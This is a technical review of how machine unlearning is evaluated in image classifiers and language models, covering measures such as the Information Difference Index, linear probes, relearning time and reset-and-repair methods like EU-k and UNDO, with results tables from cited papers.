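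The results for a random tenth of the training data were much weaker. The table shows the accuracy of a membership inference attack, which should match the figure for the retrained model:

| Dataset | Original model | Retrained model | Representation Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.0% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.5% | 68.7% | 70.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 79.2% | 73.0% | 75.6% |

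On the two CIFAR datasets, these figures are closer to those of the original model than to the retrained baseline, although Almudévar and Ortega describe them as close to the baseline. This is because randomly chosen images share regions of feature space with retained ones, whereas a deleted class has its own region, which the transformation can move without disturbing the others. If the features of the two sets have the same distribution, the transformation that minimises the loss moves every image about 0.1% of the way towards the average, which changes almost nothing.

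The main version of the transformation is linear, as is the output layer that follows it, so the two can be combined into a single linear layer. The method is therefore equivalent to changing only the network's last layer. The earlier layers still encode the forget set, so Almudévar and Ortega claim protection only against attackers who cannot inspect the network's internals.

### What each method keeps

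| Method | Keeps | Removes | Substitute for a retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoTUS | The accuracy expected on new images | Extra accuracy and confidence on the forget set | The original model's accuracy on unseen data |
| Forgetting-MarI | Average predictions on the retain set | The shift in those averages when the forget set is added | The model's own predictions on the retain set |
| Representation Unlearning | Features of retained images | Everything that distinguishes forgotten images from one another | The average of all features |

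Only the first two are designed to preserve what the forget set has in common with the retain set. Taken literally, Representation Unlearning's forget condition would remove even the information that a deleted photograph shows a cat, although a model retrained without it could usually still classify the photograph correctly.

All three measures describe groups of examples, but a deletion request may concern a single photograph, and none of them gives a useful answer for that case. Accuracy on one image is either 0% or 100%, so LoTUS's target of 85% cannot be met. One cat among thousands hardly changes the average predictions, so its marginal information is near zero from the start. A transformation that has to leave all the other cats in place cannot move this one very far.

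## When accuracy falls but the information stays

A classifier can completely stop recognising a class when only its last layer has changed. This could be a useful forgetting step in forget-and-relearn, because later training could build on the unchanged layers. But it is a failure for someone who wants the images of that class removed, because the unchanged layers still hold whatever they learned from those images. Common tests of unlearning often do not detect this failure.

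### Head distillation

Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024) deliberately built such a case in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and chose one of the ten classes to delete. They then froze the encoder (every layer except the last) and retrained only the head (the output layer) to match the original model's probabilities, with the deleted class removed and the rest rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if the original model gave a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for deer, the target after deleting cats would be 0.67 for dog and 0.33 for deer.

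This procedure, called head distillation, took 6.2 seconds. Jeon and colleagues compared it with five published unlearning methods, which took roughly 30 to 60 times as long. All six methods reduced accuracy on the deleted class to zero. Head distillation came closest to the retrained model on a membership inference attack and second closest as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the models' predictions. Its test accuracy was comparable to that of the other methods.

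Training accuracy cannot be used to detect the problem either. If the original model classified all 50,000 training images correctly, a head-distilled model and a retrained one could both score 90% by misclassifying only the 5,000 deleted images. That score is well inside the accuracy band, and both models hold plenty of information about the training data as a whole.

To test what information the encoders still contained, Jeon and colleagues gave each unlearned model a randomly initialised head. They froze the encoder and trained the head on a random 2% of the original training data, or about 1,000 images, of which about 100 would belong to the deleted class. On new images of that class, the retrained model reached at most 41% accuracy, while models from three unlearning methods, including training with random labels, exceeded 82%. The encoders of those three models had kept the class easy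 to recognise, although the models' original outputs had shown no sign of it.

### The Information Difference Index

Jeon and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure that covers the whole encoder. Let Y be 1 if an image belongs to the forget set and 0 otherwise, and let Z be a layer's output for that image. The mutual information I(Z;Y) measures how much information Z contains about Y. If one image in ten belongs to the forget set, Y has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so I(Z;Y) cannot exceed 0.47 bits at any layer.

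They estimate this quantity with a contrastive loss called InfoNCE. For a batch of K images, it is the average over k of

log [ exp(f(zₖ)·g(yₖ)) / (1/K) Σⱼ exp(f(zₖ)·g(yⱼ)) ]

Here f is a trainable network that takes the layer's output as input, and g is one of two trainable vectors, chosen by the value of Y. The average is high when each image's features match its own label better than the labels of the other images in the batch. Maximising the average over f and g gives an estimate of the mutual information, in nats if the logarithm is natural. For f, the researchers copy the architecture of the layers after the one under test, add a projection layer and train everything from new random weights.

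The Information Difference Index (IDI) adds up the estimates over the layers and places the unlearned model on a scale between the other two:

IDI = Σ [I(unlearned) − I(retrained)] / Σ [I(original) − I(retrained)]

An index of 0 matches the retrained model and an index of 1 matches the original. Suppose the estimates for three layers add up to 1.35 bits for the original model, 1.05 for the retrained one and 1.17 for the unlearned one. The index is 0.12/0.30, or 0.4. Head distillation scores 1 because it keeps the original encoder.

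For the deletion of one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet18, Jeon and colleagues report these results:

| Model | Membership attack | Test accuracy | IDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 10.6% | 95.6% | 0 |
| More training on the retain set | 0.2% | 95.1% | 0.671 |
| Random labels | 0.0% | 95.7% | 0.830 |
| SALUN | 0.0% | 95.4% | 0.936 |
| Gradient ascent | 25.4% | 93.1% | 0.334 |
| SCRUB | 19.7% | 95.4% | −0.056 |
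| COLA | 12.6% | 95.4% | 0.010 |

SALUN changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set. SCRUB trains the model to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere. On the membership attack, the two are about equally far from the retrained model, with gaps of 10.6 and 9.1 percentage points. The index separates them almost completely. (Methods that reset or retrain the last layers scored between −0.349 and 0.675 on this test.)

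COLA, short for "collapse and align", is Jeon and colleagues' own method. Its first phase trains the encoder to pull images of the same retained class into tight clusters. This phase does not use the forget set, whose features lose their separate region and end up in the clusters of other classes. The second phase trains the whole network on the retain set so that the head fits the altered encoder. COLA took 4.9 minutes, compared with 155 minutes for retraining.

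A method's score on one task does not reliably predict its score on another. When the researchers deleted five classes from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, SCRUB's index rose to 0.517 and SALUN's fell to 0.343, while COLA's stayed close to zero, at 0.040.

A negative index means that the features contain less information about the forget set than a retrained model's features do. Jeon and colleagues call this over-unlearning. A retrained network normally groups images of an unfamiliar class to some extent, because they share shapes and textures with images of familiar classes. An encoder that cannot separate them at all has also lost some general ability, and an observer may be able to tell from this loss which class was deleted. SCRUB's index of −0.056 is a small overshoot, though several times the standard deviation across five trials.

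The index also depends on how the information is estimated. As with the derivation behind LoTUS, if every image had different features, the exact mutual information would be the same for all three models, and the index would be zero divided by zero. The measured differences exist because f has limited data and a fixed architecture, and a more capable f could shrink them. Jeon and colleagues found that the ranking of methods stayed stable when they changed the ratio of forgotten to retained images, but this does not test other choices of f.

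The score also depends on the retrained model, which a company would not normally have. Jeon and colleagues suggest using any available unlearned model as the reference instead. A score of zero then means only that the two models are alike. Using the unlearned model in the example above as its own reference would give it a perfect score.

### Linear probes and the retrained model

A linear probe is a new linear classifier trained on the outputs of a frozen layer. The new heads trained on 2% of the data were probes of this kind. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, trained theirs on the full dataset, including the forget set. With a ResNet18, the probes reached these accuracies on the deleted classes:

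| Model | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class | CIFAR-100, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 75.0% | 75.9% |
| Retrained | 77.4% | 85.2% | 60.9% |
| Random labels | 92.5% | 79.0% | 72.1% |
| SALUN | 92.6% | 77.8% | 72.7% |
| SCRUB | 74.8% | 72.4% | 66.9% |

Only scores above the retrained model's, shown in the second row, are evidence of residual information. Without that row, all three columns of figures would suggest that every method had left the class almost intact. But after the deletion of a single CIFAR-100 class, the retrained model scored higher than all the others. It had never seen the class, so the probe must have relied on features learned from the other 99. Compared with the retrained model, random labels and SALUN left some information behind on CIFAR-10 and in the ten-class test, while SCRUB did so only in the ten-class test.

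The retrained model's score depends on how much the probe can learn. For one CIFAR-10 class and a ResNet18, it was at most 41% in Jeon and colleagues' test and 77% in this test, where the probe saw the whole dataset. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) warn that labelled images of the deleted class can teach a new classifier to recognise it even if the encoder kept little of its original structure. Using a probe trained on few examples, or one that only assigns each image to the class with the nearest average features, reduces this risk. On the nearest-average test, the retrained CIFAR-10 model scored 47% and SALUN scored 94%.

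Gao and colleagues also explain how a network can stop predicting a class but keep its features. Late in training, the last-layer features of each class gather around their average, and the output layer's weights for that class point in the same direction as the average. Unlearning mostly turns the deleted class's weights away from its average, so the network never predicts that class, but the class's features stay clustered. To check this, they applied several unlearning methods to the output layer alone. With SALUN on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the deleted class was zero whether they changed only the output layer or the full network, and accuracy on the retained classes was 93.4% and 93.2%, respectively.

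Their remedy sets each class's output weights equal to its average features, so unlearning can no longer succeed by turning the weights away from those features. Combined with UNSIR, a method that damages the network with artificial noise and then repairs it, this lowered the probe's accuracy on the deleted CIFAR-10 class to 31%. Gao and colleagues count scoring below the retrained model as an advantage, but if the aim is to match a network that never saw the data, 31% is too low, just as a negative index is. The remedy also failed in some combinations. With random labels, the model itself still classified 81% of the deleted class correctly.

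*Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) compares features directly using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two networks arrange the same images in the same way, apart from rotation and scale. Yong and colleagues trained ten models without one CIFAR-10 class. On images of that class, pairs of these models had a CKA between 0.78 and 0.84. The original model's average CKA with them was 0.58, and SCRUB, an unlearning method, moved the model further from them, to 0.52. SCRUB's index in Jeon and colleagues' test was still close to zero, so a model can carry the right amount of information in an arrangement that no retrained model would have.

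All seven unlearning methods that Yong and colleagues tested produced models whose similarity scores, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), fell outside the range for retrained models. This is weaker evidence of residual information than a probe gives, because damage to the model also lowers similarity. For example, UNSIR had a CKA of 0.02 on the deleted class, and its accuracy on the retained classes had fallen to 28%.

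### Relearning time

Another approach is to train the unlearned model on the deleted data again and measure how long it takes to recover. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* counts the passes through the deleted data until the loss on it reaches a fixed threshold. Networks unlearned by training with random labels, or by training to raise the loss on the deleted data, recovered very quickly, although both methods had done well on error rates for whole-class deletion. Networks scrubbed with noise took longer, closer to the time a retrained model needed. The paper concludes that the first two methods had removed very little information from the weights.

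Forget-and-relearn tries to exploit quick recovery of accuracy, but in unlearning, quick recovery suggests that the network kept unwanted features of the forget set. However, general features also speed up recovery. A network that recognises cats, horses and deer will learn dogs faster than an untrained one, so a short relearning time means little unless it is compared with the time for a model retrained without the forget set.

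Yong and colleagues made that comparison. They trained each model on only five images of the deleted class and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on new images of it:

| Model | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on retained classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
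| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac unlearning | 0 of 3 | Not reached | Not applicable |

SSD, which shrinks weights that matter mainly to the forget set, and POUR-D, which alters the internal features, both recovered faster than any retrained model and lost less accuracy elsewhere. Each had only two or three successful runs, so the exact times are uncertain, but the ranges do not overlap. SCRUB's time would have been misleading by itself because the network came close to giving every image the deleted class's label, which would score 100% on that class and 0% on the others.

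Dehghani and colleagues combine the two accuracies into a relearning score. R₁ is 1 minus the drop in accuracy on the retained classes, and R₂ is the gain on the deleted class. The score is their harmonic mean, 2R₁R₂/(R₁ + R₂). If retraining the head lowers accuracy on the retained classes by 5 percentage points and raises it on the deleted class by 60, the score is 0.74. With the same gain but a drop of 90 points, the score is 0.17.

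To avoid teaching the class again, Dehghani and colleagues update the head without using any real images. On CIFAR-10, this raised average accuracy on the deleted class from zero to 33% for retrained models. Accuracy also reached 33% for SCRUB and 96% for Bad Teacher. Because even retrained models recover some accuracy, they subtract the retrained model's score for the same class. If a method's score is high but no higher than the retrained model's, they interpret it as general relearnability, not as a trace of the deleted images. A higher score than the retrained model's shows only that the class is unusually easy to restore, not that anyone could reconstruct a particular training photograph.

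### Recovering facts that cannot be guessed

General features help much less with arbitrary facts. A language model that knows many birthdays has no way to work out another one. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use such facts to separate removed information from hidden information. Their definition of removal is

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure and Y is the correct answer to a question. In their example, the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, the weights after unlearning should have the same distribution.

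Calculating this quantity directly is impractical, so they test for it in four steps:

1. Choose a set of facts that reveal nothing about one another.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Train the model again on four-fifths of them.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The training in step 3 does not teach the model the answers for step 4. If those answers come back, the model must already have held them, and the training only removed a general tendency not to give them. Deeb and Roger's main objection to relearning time is that nobody knows how many steps a model should need to learn a fact that is truly absent. Their test avoids this problem. They also prefer it to linear probes, which read activations and can miss information present in the weights.

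One dataset pairs major events of the twentieth century with the years they happened. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had learned these dates during pretraining. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the untouched fifth after step 3, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For information from pretraining, this rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested, as long as they kept good performance on other tasks.

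The second dataset contains random birth years for invented people, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high for one method but was below 35% for the other two. That is near the lowest possible value, because the questions are multiple-choice and a model that had not seen the birth years before scored up to 31.2% after training on four-fifths of them. If the original model answers nearly everything correctly, a complete loss of the facts would still give a recovery rate of about 30%. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallower changes than pretraining does, and that these are easier to reverse. Tests that delete recently fine-tuned facts may therefore make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

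They also checked that the test can detect information known to be present. They taught a model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first. Unlearning lowered accuracy on the forget set to 35%, and training on the other facts brought it back to 83%. A low recovery rate still does not prove removal, because a method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, and restoring some facts would then not restore the rest.

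### Later tests on language models

Much of the later work uses TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers fine-tune a model on profiles of 200 invented authors and then try to make it forget some of them. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2026) extended TOFU to five languages and found that unlearning acted mainly on the later layers. A single adjustment to the internal activations brought back 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model, so facts learned in fine-tuning can also survive unlearning.

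Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, developed a measure similar to the Information Difference Index. They found that linear probes could still tell from a model's activations whether a text belonged to the forget set. They then split the information that the original model's activations carry about this into two parts:

information in the original = information unique to the original + information shared with the unlearned model

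The information that the original model carries about the forgotten data can be split into the part that unlearning removed and the part that the unlearned model still shares, called "residual knowledge". If the original carries 0.8 bits and shares 0.5 of them with the unlearned model, unlearning has removed 0.3 bits. The shared part can be estimated by training one probe on each model and requiring the two probes to make the same predictions.

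The estimate is a lower bound, so information may remain even when the value is near zero, though a high value is a warning. Goel and colleagues cite a form of Fano's inequality to connect probe errors with information, but it is uninformative for a yes-or-no label because its lower bound on the error rate is never above zero. A tighter form gives a useful result. If half the texts belong to the forget set and a probe classifies 90% of texts correctly, the activations carry at least 0.53 bits of information about membership in that set.

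A larger problem is that their two quantities compare the unlearned model with the original, not with a retrained one. A probe might recognise forget-set texts by names or topics that a model never trained on those texts would also represent. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives an example. Of 40 TOFU questions about deleted material, the original model answered 23 exactly as in its training data. The retrained model also correctly answered the first two of those 23, which asked for an author's gender and birthplace. Of the first three, only the third, about the occupations of the author's parents, could show whether an unlearning method had worked.

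Related facts cause a similar problem. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), a fact that a model no longer recalls directly can often still be inferred from other facts. For example, a model that has lost the name of someone's grandmother can still work it out if it knows the person's mother and the mother's mother. The paper proposes deleting enough supporting facts to prevent every such inference. But if those facts belong to the retain set, a retrained model could make the same inference, so deleting them goes beyond removing the influence of the forget set. Deeb and Roger avoid the issue by choosing independent facts, so their test cannot cover general skills.

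Unlearning may do more than change a model's answers. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) measured how closely each fact was connected to the rest of a model's knowledge. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After one unlearning method, the correlations became negative (−0.14 to −0.25). They take this result, together with an experiment on whether the connections cause unlearned facts to leak, as evidence that unlearning acts on the underlying structure of knowledge. But the negative correlations are weak, accounting for at most about 6% of the variation between facts, and a method can change that structure without removing the information in it.

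### When users see only the answers

Some owners may not need to remove information from the weights. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) defines success entirely by outputs. For any question, the probability that the model reveals a deleted fact must stay below a small limit ε, while its general ability stays about the same. If users can only query a classifier through a company's server, head distillation could meet the equivalent standard. Yong and colleagues agree that output tests are useful in this setting, and Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach may sometimes be sufficient.

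The words "for any question" are hard to check because a test can try only some questions, and Deeb and Roger warn that such tests tend to overestimate how well information is protected. The standard also applies only to the current model. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning an unlearned model on a separate, harmless dataset can bring deleted content back, and attributes these failures to syntax. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* reports that after ordinary training on new facts, removing a single direction from each weight update restored recall of the old facts. An owner who relies on output tests would therefore have to repeat them after every round of training, and could not safely release the weights.

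## Resetting part of a network as a way to remove specific data

Later-layer forgetting (LLF) resets the last layers of a network and then trains it on the whole dataset, so the network soon relearns much of what it lost. If the retraining leaves out the examples to be deleted (the forget set), the same reset becomes a method of machine unlearning. Many unlearning methods similarly damage a network by resetting some of its weights or adding noise to them, then repair it in a way meant to avoid reteaching the deleted examples.

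### What repair can and cannot restore

A random reset treats deleted and retained examples alike, so any difference between them must come from the repair. Suppose someone asks for 100 of the 1,020 flower images to be deleted, and the model's owner resets the last layers. If the repair uses all 1,020 images, as LLF does, the network relearns the 100. If the repair uses only the other 920, and the early layers kept nothing specific to the 100, the network should classify about 51 of the 100 correctly, as it would new images.

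That condition can be stated more exactly. Let K be the weights that the reset keeps and V the weights after the repair, and let D_f and D_r be the forget and retain sets. If the repair uses only K, the retain set and fresh random numbers, the data-processing inequality gives

I(V; D_f | D_r) ≤ I(K; D_f | D_r)

Both sides of the inequality measure information about the forget set that the retain set does not provide. Repair can reduce this information by overwriting the kept weights, but it cannot raise it above what those weights held. If the reset replaces every weight, K is empty, both sides are zero, and the procedure is retraining. The inequality may not hold if the repair uses the forget set or copies the original model's predictions, because those predictions depend on the weights that the reset destroyed.

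The weights that are not reset can still hold a lot of information about the data to be removed. In Maini and colleagues' experiments, resetting a single layer and repairing it without the wrongly labelled images usually failed to remove the wrong labels. This raises the question of how many layers need to be reset.

### EU-k and CF-k

Two simple methods, EU-k and CF-k, differ only in whether they include a reset. Both freeze the earlier layers and train the last k layers on the retain set. EU-k (for "exact unlearning") reinitialises those k layers first, while CF-k (for "catastrophic forgetting") starts from their existing values. EU-k uses the same kind of reset as LLF, but LLF lets the early layers keep learning. Despite its name, EU-k is not exact unlearning for the whole network, because the frozen layers were trained on the deleted data.

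Jeon and colleagues tested both methods by deleting one class from a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and five classes from a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. On their Information Difference Index, 0 matches a retrained model and 1 matches the original:

| Model | CIFAR-10, index | CIFAR-10, test accuracy | ImageNet, index | ImageNet, retain set accuracy | ImageNet, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
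| Retrained | 0 | 95.6% | 0 | 88.8% | 75.9% |
| EU-5 | 0.528 | 95.3% | 0.183 | 79.6% | 71.2% |
| CF-5 | 0.675 | 95.5% | 0.701 | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| EU-10 | −0.349 | 93.6% | −0.051 | 71.8% | 65.8% |
| CF-10 | −0.060 | 95.0% | 0.608 | 80.9% | 72.3% |

All four methods lowered accuracy on the deleted classes to zero or nearly zero. On CIFAR-10, they took between 1.5 and 2.4 minutes, compared with 155 minutes for retraining. But resetting five layers left about half of the excess information, and resetting ten removed too much and lowered test accuracy by 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 10 points on ImageNet.

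The reset was not always necessary. On CIFAR-10, CF-10 came closer to zero than EU-10 and was more accurate. On ImageNet, the two EU methods removed much more than the CF methods, but they trained for more than twice as long (about 193 minutes versus 82), so the reset may not explain the whole difference.

These results give no simple rule for choosing k. The same number of layers is a smaller share of a ResNet50 than of a ResNet18 (ten layers are a fifth of the first and more than half of the second), yet EU-5 left less residual information in the ResNet50. A membership inference attack would also have been an unreliable guide. On ImageNet, CF-5 came closest of the four methods to the retrained model on that test (10.2% against 9.4%), but it had the highest index.

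On CIFAR-10, EU-k's index goes from positive to negative between k = 5 and k = 10, so a depth in between might score close to zero. The network could still differ from a retrained one, because the index adds up differences across layers, and these can cancel out. Suppose each of a network's three blocks of layers originally carries 0.45 bits about which images belong to the forget set, and in a retrained model the blocks carry 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If a method freezes the first block and the other two end up with 0.35 and 0.25, the total is 1.05 bits, the same as for the retrained model, so the index is zero even though the first block still carries its original 0.45 bits.

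### Erasing and repairing in the NeurIPS competition

A 2023 NeurIPS competition tested many methods of this kind on the same task. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) analysed seven of the eight highest-ranked entries from 1,121 teams. The model was a ResNet18 that sorted photographs of faces into ten age groups. The forget set contained all the images of certain people, about 2% of the training data, and unlearning could take at most about a fifth of the time retraining needed.

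Most entries had an "erase" phase followed by a "repair" phase:

| Entry | Erase | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Fanchuan | Push predictions on the forget set towards uniform, then away from those on the retain set | Train on the retain set |
| Kookmin | Reinitialise 30% of the convolutional weights, chosen by gradient | Train on the retain set, with smaller updates for the kept weights |
| Seif | Add noise to the convolutional weights | Train on the retain set, giving most weight to the largest class |
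| Sebastian | Reinitialise the smallest 99% of weights | Train on the retain set and match how uncertain the original model was |
| Amnesiacs | Reinitialise the first and last layers | Imitate the original model on held-out images, then train on the retain set |
| Sun | Reinitialise the last layer, then add noise to random layers | Train on the retain set |
| Forget | Repeatedly reinitialise random layers | Imitate the original model on noisy retain-set images |

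Triantafillou and colleagues scored each deleted image separately. They ran the original training, retraining and unlearning many times, recorded the probability each final model gave the image's correct class, and looked for the thresholds that best separated unlearned models from retrained ones. They used the error rates of this attack to estimate ε, the parameter that limits how far the distributions of unlearned and retrained models can differ. If the attack mistakes 10% of each kind of model for the other, ε is about 2.2, and at 45% it is about 0.2 (taking δ as zero). An image's points halved with each additional 0.5 in ε. To get the final score, they multiplied the average points per image by the unlearned model's accuracy on the retain set and on test images, each relative to a retrained model's.

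Several of the seven entries beat established methods such as SCRUB and SALUN. The Sebastian entry, which resets 99% of the weights, had the best forgetting score, but its score fell the most when accuracy was also counted. On a second dataset of handwritten characters, it was by far the best method, even with its settings unchanged. Fanchuan, which had won the competition without resetting any weights, did not work well on that dataset at any of the settings the researchers tried.

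Fine-tuning on the retain set alone, with no erase phase, was the weakest method. The fine-tuned models still classified 93.6% of the forget set correctly, compared with 85.6% for retrained models. Leaving out the deleted images was not enough to remove their influence when training started from weights that already fitted them. Average accuracy would not have ranked the other methods reliably, since several with similar gaps from retraining had very different forgetting scores.

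Three entries used the original model during repair, which could in principle bring back information that the reset had removed. This did not prevent good results, because two of them, Sebastian and Forget, had the highest forgetting scores. The choice of images may be what protected them. The original model's predictions for retained faces probably reveal little about the deleted ones, whereas its predictions for the deleted faces would teach the old answers directly. (One passage in the paper's appendix describes Forget as using the forget set, but the main text and the formula both give the retain set.)

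The repair phase cannot simply be swapped between methods. When the researchers replaced Kookmin's repair phase with Seif's, Kookmin's score rose slightly, but the same change made Fanchuan worse and less consistent. They did not retune the settings after the swap. The images that were hardest to remove also differed considerably between Sebastian and Forget, so good average scores can hide failures on different images.

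The scores depend only on the models' outputs, so they do not measure how much information remained in the weights. The Sebastian entry keeps only 1% of the weights, or about 110,000 in a ResNet18. At the lowest capacity measured for language models, those weights could still store about 86,000 bits, while the labels of the roughly 490 deleted images amount to at most about 1,600 bits.

### Subtracting part of the training history

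Amnesiac unlearning reverses past weight updates. During training, the owner records which examples each batch contained and how the batch changed the weights. To delete an example, the owner subtracts the weight changes made by every batch that included it. Those batches also contained retained examples, so the subtraction damages the model's other knowledge, and the owner usually repairs it by training briefly on the retain set.

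Gogineni and Nadimi (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, avoid the repair by subtracting less. If Δw is the update to one layer and P is a mask of ones and zeros, they store and later subtract only P ⊙ Δw. The masks discard up to about 90% of the updates in the early layers and 40–50% in the last ones, which on average cuts storage by 75%. In each test, they deleted one class:

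| Dataset and network | Retraining | Full subtraction | Partial subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer network | 97.9% | 59.6% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 73.6% | 13.6% | 73.7% |
| House numbers, ResNet18 | 92.2% | 17.2% | 89.6% |
| Organ scans, ResNet50 | 92.8% | 18.0% | 89.9% |

The figures are accuracies on the retained classes. Accuracy on the deleted class was zero in every case.

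Subtracting only part of an update can work better than subtracting all of it. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and each training step moves it halfway towards a number. Training on 4 moves it to 2, and then training on 1 moves it to 1.5. Subtracting the full first update gives −0.5, but training on 1 alone would have given 0.5. Subtracting half of the first update gives the right answer, because the second step had already undone the other half. By this reasoning, older updates need smaller corrections. The masks don't make this adjustment, because they depend on a layer's depth and not on an update's age.

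The evidence that the method removes information is weak. Gogineni and Nadimi discard as much of each update as they can while keeping accuracy on the deleted class at zero, but changing the output layer alone can also produce zero accuracy. The method does not remove the discarded part of each update from the model, and this part is largest in the early layers. They call membership inference a key performance indicator in their introduction but report only accuracies in their results. *Unlearning Isn’t Forgetting* (2026) finds that many methods for deleting classes pass standard tests but leave traces of the deleted class.

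They also apply masks to two methods that train on the deleted data. One uses random wrong labels, and the other raises the loss on that data. They recommend changing mostly the early layers for the first method and mostly the later layers for the second, and justify both choices by arguing that early layers hold general features. Masking improved average accuracy on the retained classes for both methods, in some tests by less than a percentage point, so the benefit may come from changing fewer weights rather than from which layers are changed.

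### Adding noise and distilling

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, directly tested whether kept weights preserve information that the repair training leaves out. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained two student models to imitate the English-only model's predictions on both languages, a process called distillation. One student started with the bilingual model's weights and the other with random weights.

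Both students matched their teacher almost perfectly. When the researchers then trained them on Korean, the student that had started as the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other was about as slow as the English-only model. A similar experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result. The students had the same teacher and training text, so the difference must have come from their starting weights.

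In practice, nobody has the English-only model, so Lee and colleagues applied an ordinary unlearning method to the bilingual model, such as training it to make uniform predictions on Korean text. They then distilled the unlearned model into a randomly initialised student. In most cases, the student resisted relearning far better than the unlearned model, and sometimes nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

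The text used for this distillation did not have to exclude Korean. The repair data can therefore include the unwanted material if a cleaned teacher provides the targets, because the student learns the teacher's answers and not the original text. However, the teacher has to keep the retained skills and lose the unwanted ones. In the arithmetic experiment, one unlearning method left a teacher with 62% accuracy on the retained skills and 6.8% on the unwanted ones, while another reached 80% and 1.3%. Students of the first teacher were less robust.

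A randomly initialised student takes a lot of training. To reduce the cost, the researchers damage the unlearned model only partly before distilling its own earlier predictions back into it. They call this method UNDO. Each weight θ becomes

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is a new random initial value, α sets how much of the old weight to replace and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, this multiplies each weight by 0.4 and adds 0.06N. Shrink and perturb, the reset that Zaidi and colleagues tested for improving accuracy, also multiplies by 0.4 but adds 0.1N. The two resets are nearly identical. What makes one of them an unlearning method is the teacher that guides the repair.

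Raising α made the model more resistant to relearning but required more distillation. For Korean, resistance rose roughly in proportion to compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. For arithmetic, meaningful gains began at about α = 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as a model retrained on filtered data and used 60–80% as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it.

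These experiments measure how quickly an ability returns, not how much information remains. We can still calculate a ceiling for the information that passes through the noise. If the old weights have the same spread as the new random values and β is 0.1, each weight can carry at most the following amount:

| α | Maximum information per weight |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.3 bits |
| 0.6 | 2.8 bits |
| 0.8 | 1.4 bits |

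These limits are close to or above the amounts that language models have been found to store per parameter, so the noise alone may leave much of the old knowledge intact. With β = 0, the weights only shrink, and anyone who knows α can restore them by dividing by 1 − α, so any lasting removal must happen during distillation. Lee and colleagues nevertheless found that β mattered much less than α, which suggests that resistance to relearning depends on how much of the network the repair has to rebuild as well as on how much information the damage destroys.

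They used α = 0.25 and β = 0 on Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model with about 2 billion parameters, to remove knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons. UNDO slowed relearning in every configuration, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by 4.88% on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers suspect that they distilled too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining did. They aimed throughout to remove an ability, with the forget set as a sample of it, so these results do not establish that UNDO can remove one person's data.

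### Damage to retained examples

One objection to using resets for unlearning is that they tend to reduce accuracy on memorised and difficult examples first. These can include rare but valid examples in the retain set, from people who did not ask for any change. The usual reply is that the repair step trains the network on these examples again. This can be enough for small datasets. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retain set was 100% after EU-5 and 99.5% after EU-10.

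On ImageNet, EU-10 classified only 71.8% of the retain set correctly, 17 percentage points less than the retrained model. More training might close this gap, but it would also use up the time that unlearning is meant to save. In the competition, Kookmin and Seif scored well on the retain set but poorly on test images. A network can thus relearn the answers to its training images without recovering all the features that helped it classify new ones.

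Accuracy can also fall much more for some groups than the average suggests. After partial subtraction, which has no repair phase, AlexNet, an older network, classified 81% of the retained organ scans correctly. Its accuracy on the three organs that Gogineni and Nadimi list individually ranged from 37% to 99%. They give no such figures for the retrained model, so some organs may have been harder to recognise from the start.

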